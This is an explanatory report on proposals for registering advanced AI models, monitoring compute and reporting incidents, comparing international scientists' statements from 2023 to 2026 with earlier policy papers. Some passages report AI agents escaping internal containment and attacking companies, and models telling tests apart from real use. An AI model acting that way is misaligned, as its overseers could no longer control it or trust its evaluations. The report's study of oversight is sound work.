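# Registration, compute monitoring and incident reporting for advanced AI in international scientists' statements and in national law

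## Advanced AI models and what governments can see of them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write, program, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Since October 2023, groups of AI scientists from China, the West and elsewhere have signed joint statements asking governments to register the most advanced models, monitor the computing power behind them, and collect reports when something goes wrong. The first statement came out of a meeting near Oxford, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley published it in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The scientists make these requests because most of the work of building a model happens on private machines, and governments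 have mostly depended on companies to tell them about it.

Definitions of "frontier" vary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). Neither definition gives regulators a number to check, so legislators usually use the amount of computation that went into training instead.

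### From the data centre to the public

A model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. Developers gather and clean huge numbers of examples, many from the internet, and run them through the model. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its next attempt. This first stage of training, called pre-training, uses the most computing power. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

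A building that holds that many chips is hard to hide, since it needs land, a great deal of electricity and deliveries from a small number of suppliers. But the same cluster can train a new model or run an old one for paying customers (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*), and the two uses look the same from outside the building. When a developer rents its machines, at least one outside party, the cloud company, can measure how much computation the developer uses without learning the details of the product. Some developers own their machines, so no cloud company can measure their use.

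Pre-training yields a base model with broad information but little polish. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model behaves as they want. Some tests check for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sometimes test models before release, but Rijo notes that they do so by agreement with the companies. The arrangement dates from November 2023, when ten countries (not including China), the European Union and ten AI companies agreed to collaborate on testing; the UK government published the chair's account as *Safety Testing* (2023). Even when a developer cooperates, testing cannot reveal everything, because models have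 become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed.

The company may start using the model internally after testing, or before testing has finished. Outsiders see this stage least. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports mounting evidence that companies use models internally, sometimes long before releasing them, and companies may eventually keep their most advanced systems internal for good. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why the internal version can also be riskier. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests. The company may also let the model read private code, run programs on company servers or start new training runs, none of which a chatbot on a website is permitted to do.

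Kwon and Casper note that internal use produces none of the signals that follow a public release whether or not the company wants them, such as user complaints, tests by researchers, press coverage and comparisons by rivals. They also compare the oversight of internal use with that of two older industries, in which regulators are involved well before anything reaches a customer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and a drug company must submit its trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and during testing.

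Outsiders can still learn of a developer's internal use of AI when it harms them. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) running inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Had the agents damaged only their own company's systems, nobody else would have been able to notice.

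Developers release models in two main ways. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers and customers send requests over the internet, so the company can log use, change the model or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, copy and modify the weights. Outside researchers can then examine the model far more closely than a closed one, but neither the developer nor anyone else can keep track of the copies. Someone can train a copy further, on a machine no authority knows about, and produce a derivative that behaves quite differently from the original.

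### Training compute, and why regulators count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places.

Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used in AI data centres when they wrote, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running at full speed for a week completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, needs some 530,000 chip-weeks, or about 53,000 of these chips for ten weeks. Newer chips are faster, and real training runs never reach the full rated speed, but the rough scale explains why so few organisations can train such a model.

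FLOP, which measures the work done over a whole training run, is easy to confuse with FLOP *per second*, which measures a machine's speed. Rules about models use FLOP, while rules about data centres use FLOP per second. A US executive order of October 2023 contained both kinds of rule.

The number of calculations used to train a model, known as training compute, helps predict what the model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and the model's "loss", a measure of how far its predictions miss. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which lowers the loss fairly predictably, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Developers have responded by using far more compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used for frontier systems has doubled about every six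 months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

The count also has practical advantages for regulators. Developers can estimate it before training starts, unlike test results or numbers of users. It is easy to calculate, and it rises with the cost of training, so a rule based on it falls on rich companies rather than small ones. Heim and Koessler add that compute providers could verify it from outside, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no regime with an independent technical means of checking that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

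The link between compute and capability is loose, and in some respects it is getting looser. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. According to estimates Heim and Koessler cite, improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, yet in 2024 fine-tuning typically added only about 1% to the compute count. Since then, a good deal of progress has come from letting a model compute for longer while it answers a question, which a count of training compute leaves out. Even *Beyond Training* (2026), which is about this last gap, keeps training compute as a useful first screen. Heim and Koessler had argued for much the same approach, using the count to find models that deserve a closer look and other means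 to decide what safeguards those models need.

### Registration, compute monitoring and incident reporting

Registration is a duty to give a public authority specified information about a model, a training run, a service or a developer, so that the government knows what exists and who is responsible for it. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a national database in which a developer would enter, before public deployment, its own details, the model's size and training compute, the type and origin of the training data, the model's security measures and any test results. Registration is already common in other industries. Food facilities that supply the US register with the FDA, and chemical makers in the EU register substances they produce in quantities above one tonne a year. A company that registers as a business must name someone to accept legal papers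 on its behalf, which is often the first thing anyone needs to sue it.

A register lists the developers who come forward. Compute monitoring helps governments learn who could build a frontier model, whether or not they have registered. It means tracking who owns or uses large amounts of AI computing power, through reports from the owners of big clusters, checks that cloud companies make on their customers, or technical devices in chips and data centres. If an organisation has rented enough chips for a frontier training run but is not on the register, officials have a reason to contact it. Officials would learn little about the model from monitoring alone because, as noted above, large amounts of computing power also have routine uses.

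Neither measure detects when a properly registered model later misbehaves. Incident reporting addresses this through a duty to tell an authority, within a set time, about a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system. Bengio and colleagues define the practice broadly enough to include both failures and misuse, during development or deployment, so an event like the one at Hugging Face would count even though the agents were running internally at their developer. In medicine, the FDA similarly collects reports of adverse events from manufacturers, doctors and patients, with details of the product and what happened to the patient. Similar reports from different hospitals can reveal a fault that no trial picked up, even though a single report may mean little.

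All of these are duties to inform, and people often confuse them with stronger measures. Under *licensing*, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model, and the authority can refuse. McKernon and colleagues say explicitly that their register should not require licensing or set mandatory standards. Anderljung and colleagues made the same distinction a year earlier, describing registration and reporting as ways to give regulators visibility, and licensing as one possible way to make developers comply with safety standards. In an *audit*, someone independent of a company examines its safety or security. *Safety testing* examines the model itself to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Officials who keep a register may well receive test results, but they don't run the tests.

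The Oxford signatories asked for independent audits as well as information. They also wanted developers of the most advanced systems to satisfy regulators that a model would not cross certain red lines (behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have), which is much closer to licensing. Someone can support the register and oppose the other requirements, and many of the arguments about these proposals are confused because one side is discussing the register and the other is discussing the licence.

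Reporting by the developer is a middle ground between a one-time entry and an inspection. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer could tell the public or a regulator about the models it uses internally: their capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards and who oversees them. Some of the newer laws require periodic reports of this sort, though these are still the company's own account.

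### Statements, declarations and scientific reports

The texts that scientists have signed since 2023 have no legal force. In this report, an international scientists' statement is a short document in which individuals from several countries endorse recommendations. Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement. Their job titles appear beside their names, but they did not commit their universities or governments. Diplomats call unofficial meetings of this kind "track II". *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) treats the format as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Heide also signed the Oxford statement and served as its press contact. Because participants speak without instructions, they can be specific, but no government has to act on what they say.

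In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed the day after CHAI published the Oxford statement, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They resolved to cooperate and encouraged companies to be transparent about their plans for measuring and reducing the danger. They did not commit to a register or to monitoring data centres. Larger gatherings tend to produce texts that are more general still. Delegations from 163 countries attended a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* describes the outcome as a summary of the discussions and of where views were converging.

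The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of evidence. Its writers make no specific policy recommendations and its advisory panel endorses no regulatory approach, so citing it in support of a register would be a mistake. It is easy to confuse with a scientists' statement because over 100 experts contributed to it, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the panel, and some of the people involved have also signed such a statement. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *Report*, and Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who are among its senior advisers, are the four people who convened the Oxford meeting and signed its call for mandatory registration. A UN scientific panel published its own preliminary assessment on 1 July 2026, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites alongside the *Report*.

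Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers priorities for safety research, and its contributors also speak for themselves. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Like the scientists' statements, theirs is non-binding and made in a personal capacity, but the signatories work inside companies that outsiders find hard to observe.

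## What the scientists' statements ask for

The meeting near Oxford was the first of five International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), each of which lasted a few days and ended in a signed statement. The others took place in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024), Shanghai (July 2025) and London (April 2026). The statements are short, and registration, compute monitoring and incident reporting rarely get more than a sentence or two each. A single word can therefore change what a statement asks for, such as whether people must register the "use" of a model as well as its creation.

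### A national register

All three measures appear in one paragraph of the Oxford statement, which IDAIS (2023) published on 31 October 2023. The signatories recommended mandatory registration for the "creation, sale or use" of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. They thought governments badly lacked insight into emerging risks and wanted registration to provide it. They covered compute monitoring and incident reporting in half a sentence, recommending that governments monitor large data centres and track AI incidents.

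These requests differ in strength. Registration would bind whoever makes, sells or uses a model, whereas monitoring and tracking are jobs for the government, with no matching duty on companies. A government could meet the literal request to "track AI incidents" by collecting newspaper reports. The signatories probably wanted more, because they also asked developers to share risk assessments, risk management policies and predictions of their systems' behaviour with the authorities, but they did not explicitly ask for a duty to report incidents.

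The demand to register copies makes sense alongside the demand for a shutdown procedure, though it looks extravagant on its own. If a system crossed a red line, the signatories wanted it and every copy terminated immediately, and they asked governments to build and keep the capacity to do this. Shutting down every copy requires knowing who holds them, although the signatories did not make this connection themselves.

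In the same month, the four conveners of the Oxford meeting also put their names to a longer paper with firmer demands, written with Bengio, Hinton and other colleagues. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) called for regulators to require model registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and to monitor model development and supercomputer use. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. It called for developers to register key information about frontier systems and their datasets throughout the life cycle, not only at release. Separately, it said governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future models and to mandate access controls for them, so a registered model would not necessarily need a license.

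The Beijing signatories asked for registration "immediately" and extended it from models to training runs. Their statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also allows the threshold for registration to be set by compute instead of capability. This fixes a practical problem with the Oxford wording, because a developer can estimate compute before training but learns what the model can do only afterwards. With a compute threshold, a government could find out about a model before it exists, although the signatories did not say that registration must come before training.

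Most of the Beijing statement is about red lines. The signatories proposed five and called the list incomplete. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
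- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would do any of these things.

The Beijing statement proposes registration as a way to enforce these red lines. Registration should give governments visibility into the most advanced AI within their borders and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". A register alone provides no such levers, and the signatories did not say whether the power to prohibit or withdraw a model should come with registration or from another law. The proposal is therefore closer to licensing than the word "registration" suggests. The last red line also matters for a register, because an entry that relies on test results is of little use if the model can deceive its testers.

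The signatories also proposed making access to global markets depend on whether a country's regulations met global standards, as determined by an international audit. Because the condition applies to countries, a company that had registered everything correctly at home could still lose its customers abroad if its government's rules were too weak. The Beijing text contains nothing about data centres, incidents, or copies and derivatives.

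### Agreements between states

Six months later in Venice, the signatories moved the measures from national regulation to agreements between governments. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called the result the group's most substantive consensus so far, though the magazine belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that each state first set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its territory. These authorities would then meet and commit to model registration and disclosures, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. An international body would bring them together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures.

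The statement does not define "tripwire", which ordinarily means a condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a response, such as a test result that obliges a developer to stop training and call the authority. It does define a related term, the *early-warning threshold*, as a level of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. This would in effect be a licensing requirement, whereas the registration scheme in the same statement requires no approval.

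Of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice texts, only Venice uses the term "incident reporting". Its list of commitments for national authorities includes incident reporting, but its list of measures that the international body would ensure includes registration, disclosure and tripwires and omits incident reporting. A later sentence gives "experts and safety authorities" the task of setting up incident reporting. The signatories may simply have failed to match the two lists, but a government that wanted to do little could argue that the international body has no right to ask about its incident reports. In a separate passage, Venice says that monitoring after release "could include" centralised databases of incidents and reports on where AI has entered critical systems.

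On computing power, the signatories asked for research into methods that would let states check each other's "declarations of significant training runs", possibly with mechanisms built into AI chips. They did not ask for data centres to be monitored yet. The declarations would go to other countries, whereas the register proposed in Beijing would inform only the developer's own government. The obligation is weak, because the signatories placed it "in the future" and introduced the whole package, including registration, as something the international community "should consider setting up", whereas the Oxford statement had used the word "mandatory".

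### Deception, then cyberattacks and biological misuse

The Shanghai meeting dealt with AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. According to IDAIS's summary, the signatories called for three things. Developers should have to give assurance of safety through evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after deployment. The international community should set verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design rather than made safe afterwards. Concordia AI, a safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, gives the same three headings in its *Special Edition* (2025) and notes that much of the content echoes the earlier dialogues.

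Neither summary mentions registration, data centres or incident reporting. The Shanghai request closest to incident reporting is monitoring after deployment. A developer that monitors its models will find incidents, but it would not have to report them to an authority unless another rule required it.

In London the subject changed again, to attacks that people carry out with AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the English original and an official Chinese translation. The signatories expected that within a year "non-state actors" with very few resources, such as criminal groups or lone individuals, would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state. They thought biological misuse was following more slowly. They asked for several measures against both:

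- Governments and developers should agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before deployment and, where necessary, a delayed release. They should fix these in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".
- Developers should let vetted defenders use a model early, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them, and should check the identity of users of the most dangerous models.
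- Governments and industry should share indicators of AI-enabled cyber threats, including across borders.
- In biology, authorities should get early access to evaluate potentially dangerous systems, under tiers of oversight modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories.
- Governments should coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

The London statement does not ask for a register of models or training runs, or for monitoring of data centres. Threat sharing overlaps with incident reporting, but its purpose is to help other companies recognise an attacker that one company has already seen. The shared indicator might be a piece of malicious code or a pattern of account activity. An incident report is just as useful when a model caused the damage without an attacker.

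The signatories also changed their approach to open-weight models. At Oxford they had asked for registration of copies and derivatives, which begins after the weights are public. In London they pointed out that such a release can't be reversed, so they asked for measures before release, including delays for models with dangerous cyber capabilities and research into removing hazardous biological material from training data. They acknowledged that filtering alone would slow the spread of such knowledge only temporarily.

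"Legal compact" is the least clear phrase in the London text. It could mean an agreement among governments, somewhat like a treaty, or one between governments and developers, more like a contract. The second reading fits the sentence better, since governments and developers would set the thresholds jointly, and the Chinese translation uses a phrase that literally means "legal contract". Neither version names the parties or any penalty for breaking the compact. But the translation is not always exact. The English original has trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

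### Joint texts outside the series

Scientists have signed other appeals since 2025, and most contain none of the three measures. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (September 2025) urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but did not say how anyone would detect a violation. The Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later. Its signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. A prohibition would need some form of compute monitoring to work, but the statement does not deal with enforcement.

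*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets priorities for research, so it cannot fairly be faulted for not proposing a register. Singapore AISI describes it as an update of the 2025 edition that takes account of autonomous agents and growing misuse, and aims to draw more public and private money into safety research. Its bibliography includes a proposal for "know-your-customer" checks by cloud companies, but citing the proposal does not amount to recommending that governments require the checks.

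An open letter of 13 October 2026 again called for incident reporting. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the signatories came from 34 countries. They proposed an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of significant security incidents. They also wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. According to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), developers would report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public. Reporting every such failure could cover far more incidents than a registry of "significant" ones, because a model that briefly reaches a forbidden website has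 also escaped containment.

This "registry" would list events, so a developer whose models had never escaped would not appear on it, however powerful those models were. It is different from the register that the Oxford signatories wanted, though the two are easy to confuse.

| Text | Registration of models | Compute monitoring | Incident reporting | Other main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Oxford, October 2023 | Mandatory for creation, sale or use above a capability threshold; covers open-source copies and derivatives | Governments monitor large data centres | Governments track incidents; no stated duty on companies | Audits, red lines, shutdown procedures |
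| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023; *Science*, May 2024 | Yes; throughout the life cycle in the *Science* version | Yes, of model development and supercomputer use | Yes, as a legal requirement | Whistleblower protection, readiness to license |
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Models and training runs above compute or capability thresholds | No | No | Five red lines, conditions on market access |
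| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Yes, through agreements between states | Research into verification only | Yes, through national authorities | Tripwires, safety cases, an international body |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 (organisers' summary) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed; monitoring after deployment | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | No | No | No | International red lines by the end of 2026 |
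| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | No | No | No | Conditional prohibition |
| Tsinghua University's text of the London statement, April 2026 | No | No | Sharing of threat indicators only | Testing under a legal compact, access controls |
| Singapore AISI, 2026 | No recommendation | No recommendation | No recommendation | Research priorities |
| Reuters on the open letter, October 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, to an international body | Containment standards, independent oversight |

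### Why the emphasis changed

Between 2023 and 2026, the IDAIS requests shifted from identifying who is building powerful models towards limiting what people can do with them. The signatories have not explained why the London statement omits registration, so any explanation has to be inferred from the texts and from individual signatories' other statements.

The statements differ partly because each meeting had its own subject. The London conference was about cyberattacks and biological misuse, so it produced measures against those, and its silence about registers need not mean that anyone had abandoned the idea. The London signatories described their cyber measures as illustrative and insufficient, and they ended with a warning about loss of control over autonomous systems, the danger that had occupied earlier meetings. The people had not changed much either. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua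 experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four Oxford conveners among the signatories. The same four had supported access controls alongside registration in the 2023 paper, so the access controls in the London statement were an old idea.

The growing urgency of the statements probably influenced the choice of subject, because a register takes time to set up and longer to become useful, whereas a company can restrict access to a model in a day. At Oxford the signatories thought AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". In Beijing it was "within our lifetimes", and in Venice catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time". In Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls, and by London they were giving the world a year.

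Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, ten days before the London meeting opened, because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). A register of developers is also the wrong tool for this kind of threat. It would have given officials Anthropic's name, which they already knew, but no information about a criminal who had opened an account under a false name. Checking customers' identities might catch such a person.

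It is less likely that the signatories dropped registration because governments had already adopted it. Some legislatures had passed laws on frontier AI by April 2026, but the signatories did not claim in the London statement that any earlier request had been met. The existing national rules they mentioned were about screening synthetic DNA and RNA.

Politics might explain more of the emphasis on testing before deployment. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* identifies such testing as the strongest point of agreement between states, so anyone hoping to influence both Washington and Beijing would have reason to put it near the top. However, the American version is a voluntary framework from June 2026 that expressly rejects mandatory licensing. The London signatories had asked for legal force two months earlier, so if they were adapting their proposals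 to suit governments, they did so only to a limited extent.

Bengio's statements since London also suggest that he has not changed his mind. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that, at a meeting during the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he argued that cybersecurity and human monitoring remain necessary but cannot be the only safeguards. He expected that if capabilities kept growing and alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals people intend) remained unsolved, some systems would almost certainly become smart enough to get past the defences. He was arguing against relying on the London measures alone, but the argument would apply equally to relying on a register. In the same week, he told the Security Council about agents that had escaped containment and launched coordinated attacks, and presented them as an unprecedented threat (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's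 speech at the UN Security Council*, 2026), whereas the London signatories had concentrated on human attackers in April.

Three weeks later he signed the letter asking for a registry of incidents. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who also signed, told the news site BetaKit that the scientists had written it because models were breaking containment during testing. The signatories ask for whatever would have helped with the most recent danger, so they asked for incident reporting again once there were serious incidents to report. No similar event has prompted them to ask for registration again. Its supporters seem to still want it but have stopped putting it first.

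### Who would register, when and with whom

Even the statements that ask for registration leave legislators to work out most of the details. In a hypothetical case, a Canadian company rents chips in Norway, trains a model above the threshold and publishes the weights. A Brazilian start-up then downloads them, trains the model further and sells access to a hospital in Kenya.

Under the Oxford wording, the Canadian company has to register the creation of the model. The start-up also has to register, because it has a copy, makes a derivative and sells it. The hospital and every doctor who types a question into the model might have to register too, because the wording covers "use". The signatories almost certainly did not intend that. They may have meant running a model as a service, but the sentence has no such limit. It is also unclear whether a derivative counts only if it is above the threshold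 itself. If the start-up made the model smaller and weaker, the authorities would learn little about frontier AI from its registration.

The Beijing statement calls for registering models and training runs so that governments can see the most advanced AI "in their borders". That wording leaves it unclear which government should receive the registration when, for example, a developer in Canada trains a model in Norway and the model is used in Kenya. Each government has a reasonable claim, so the company might have to register three times. If each government assumed that another was responsible, the company would not register at all. The Venice statement offers a partial solution by proposing an international body that could settle such questions. That body would make sure that states keep registers, but the text does not say that it would keep one of its own.

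It is just as unclear when a model must be registered. Its "creation" could mean the first or the last day of training, and a model that a company keeps improving may have no last day. The revised paper in *Science* handles this best, because information covering a model's whole life cycle has to be updated. The Beijing statement refers to "training runs", which at least places the duty near the beginning.

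These details determine whether a register covers models that a company uses only internally. Oxford's "creation" and Beijing's "training runs" both include models that are never released to the public. It is unclear whether Venice's "model registration" does. In the London statement, testing comes before "deployment" and the remedy is a delayed release, so a model kept inside the company could escape both, unless deployment includes internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face three months after the London meeting were running inside OpenAI, so a delayed release would not have stopped them. The October letter's duty to report containment failures would have applied only after they had escaped.

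No statement names the authority that should keep the register. The Oxford statement refers to governments and regulators, the Beijing statement to domestic regulators, and the Venice statement to domestic AI safety authorities. These terms could refer to very different offices. An AI safety institute has staff who understand the models but may have no power to demand anything from a company. A trade ministry or a police force has that power but may not understand the information it receives.

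## How the proposals were developed and how they reached governments

Officials and researchers had worked for years on versions of registration, compute monitoring and incident reporting for AI before the scientists met near Oxford. Several signatories had written some of the earlier proposals.

### Before the first statement

Early registration and reporting measures mostly covered particular uses of AI. According to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022), a US executive order already required federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and guidance for banks recommended an inventory of every model a bank ran. The European Union was considering compulsory incident reporting and a public register of high-risk systems. No government agency kept a public database of AI incidents, so volunteers compiled their own from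 public reports. But a list of uses is a poor way to track a model like the one behind ChatGPT, because its developer doesn't know in advance what people will do with it.

Other researchers were looking for ways to check what AI developers said about themselves. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers share information about incidents and precisely measure the computing power of individual projects. At least five of its many authors later signed an IDAIS statement: Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield, Elizabeth Seger, Brian Tse and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the paper.

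Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a detailed design for compute monitoring (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind). It would let a government check that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips to break agreed rules on training:

1. The chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, which an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
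3. Authorities follow chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.

Shavit left consumer devices out of the scheme and wanted to keep developers' models and data confidential. Parts of the scheme depended on solving open technical problems, including how to prove that a particular run produced a particular set of weights. The Oxford signatories asked for much less, recommending that governments monitor large data centres. The Venice text is closer to Shavit's idea because it includes research into checking other countries' training runs.

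The register of models can be traced more directly to *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published in July 2023, which argued that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose. Hadfield was a professor at the University of Toronto, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company. They proposed setting the registration threshold slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would have to confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not have to hand over the model itself.

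The July proposal would also have made it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model. Only developers would have to register. Their customers would have to avoid unregistered models, so a hospital would ask its supplier for proof of registration and file nothing itself. Hadfield signed the Oxford statement three months later, and the proposal may explain that statement's puzzling word "use". If the signatories had this scheme in mind, they combined the developer's duty and the customer's duty in one phrase.

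The ban on unregistered models would also make removal from the register a serious penalty, because nobody could lawfully use a removed model and it would lose its market. In their 2023 article, Hadfield and her co-authors proposed removal as the minimum penalty for deceptive disclosures. This is one example of the "levers" against dangerous models that the Beijing signatories, again including Hadfield, later expected registration to provide, though they did not explain how it would do so.

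In the same month, Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Besides registration, they discussed voluntary disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection as sources of information, and warned that governments would have to protect what they collected from theft. They thought licences were probably justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. To find models worth regulating, they suggested initially looking at very large training runs, and estimated that 10²⁶ FLOP might exceed the compute used to train any model by then.

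The 24 authors included Shavit, Hadfield and Robert Trager, who signed from the Beijing meeting onwards. Others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have to register under the proposal. According to a note in the paper, being an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

Bengio and colleagues cited both July texts in a footnote when they asked for the three measures in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published on 24 October 2023. Six of them also signed the Oxford statement, which came out a week later. Both the paper and the statement ask developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. They clearly share an origin, but it is impossible to tell which was written first, because nobody has said who drafted the Oxford paragraph on registration and CHAI dates the meeting only to "earlier this month". Hadfield is the only person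 whose name is on the registry article, *Frontier AI Regulation*, the October paper and the Oxford statement. Seger and Fynn Heide, who also signed the Oxford statement, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as did Markus Anderljung.

### How a dialogue works

Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting. CHAI lists the partners as itself, the non-profit research group FAR AI, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private conversations on politics. Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to develop the meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* reports that the Forum began as a project inside FAR AI and left in the second half of 2024. It is now an independent non-profit, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced.

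The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. One of its funders is the Packard Foundation, a large American charity. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two one-year grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

Each meeting has a local partner, often one with ties to a signatory. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the Shanghai meeting. The Berggruen Institute hosted the Venice meeting, where its president, Dawn Nakagawa, was a signatory. The Forum co-hosted the London meeting with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Trager directs. According to Tsinghua University, that meeting took place at the Royal Society.

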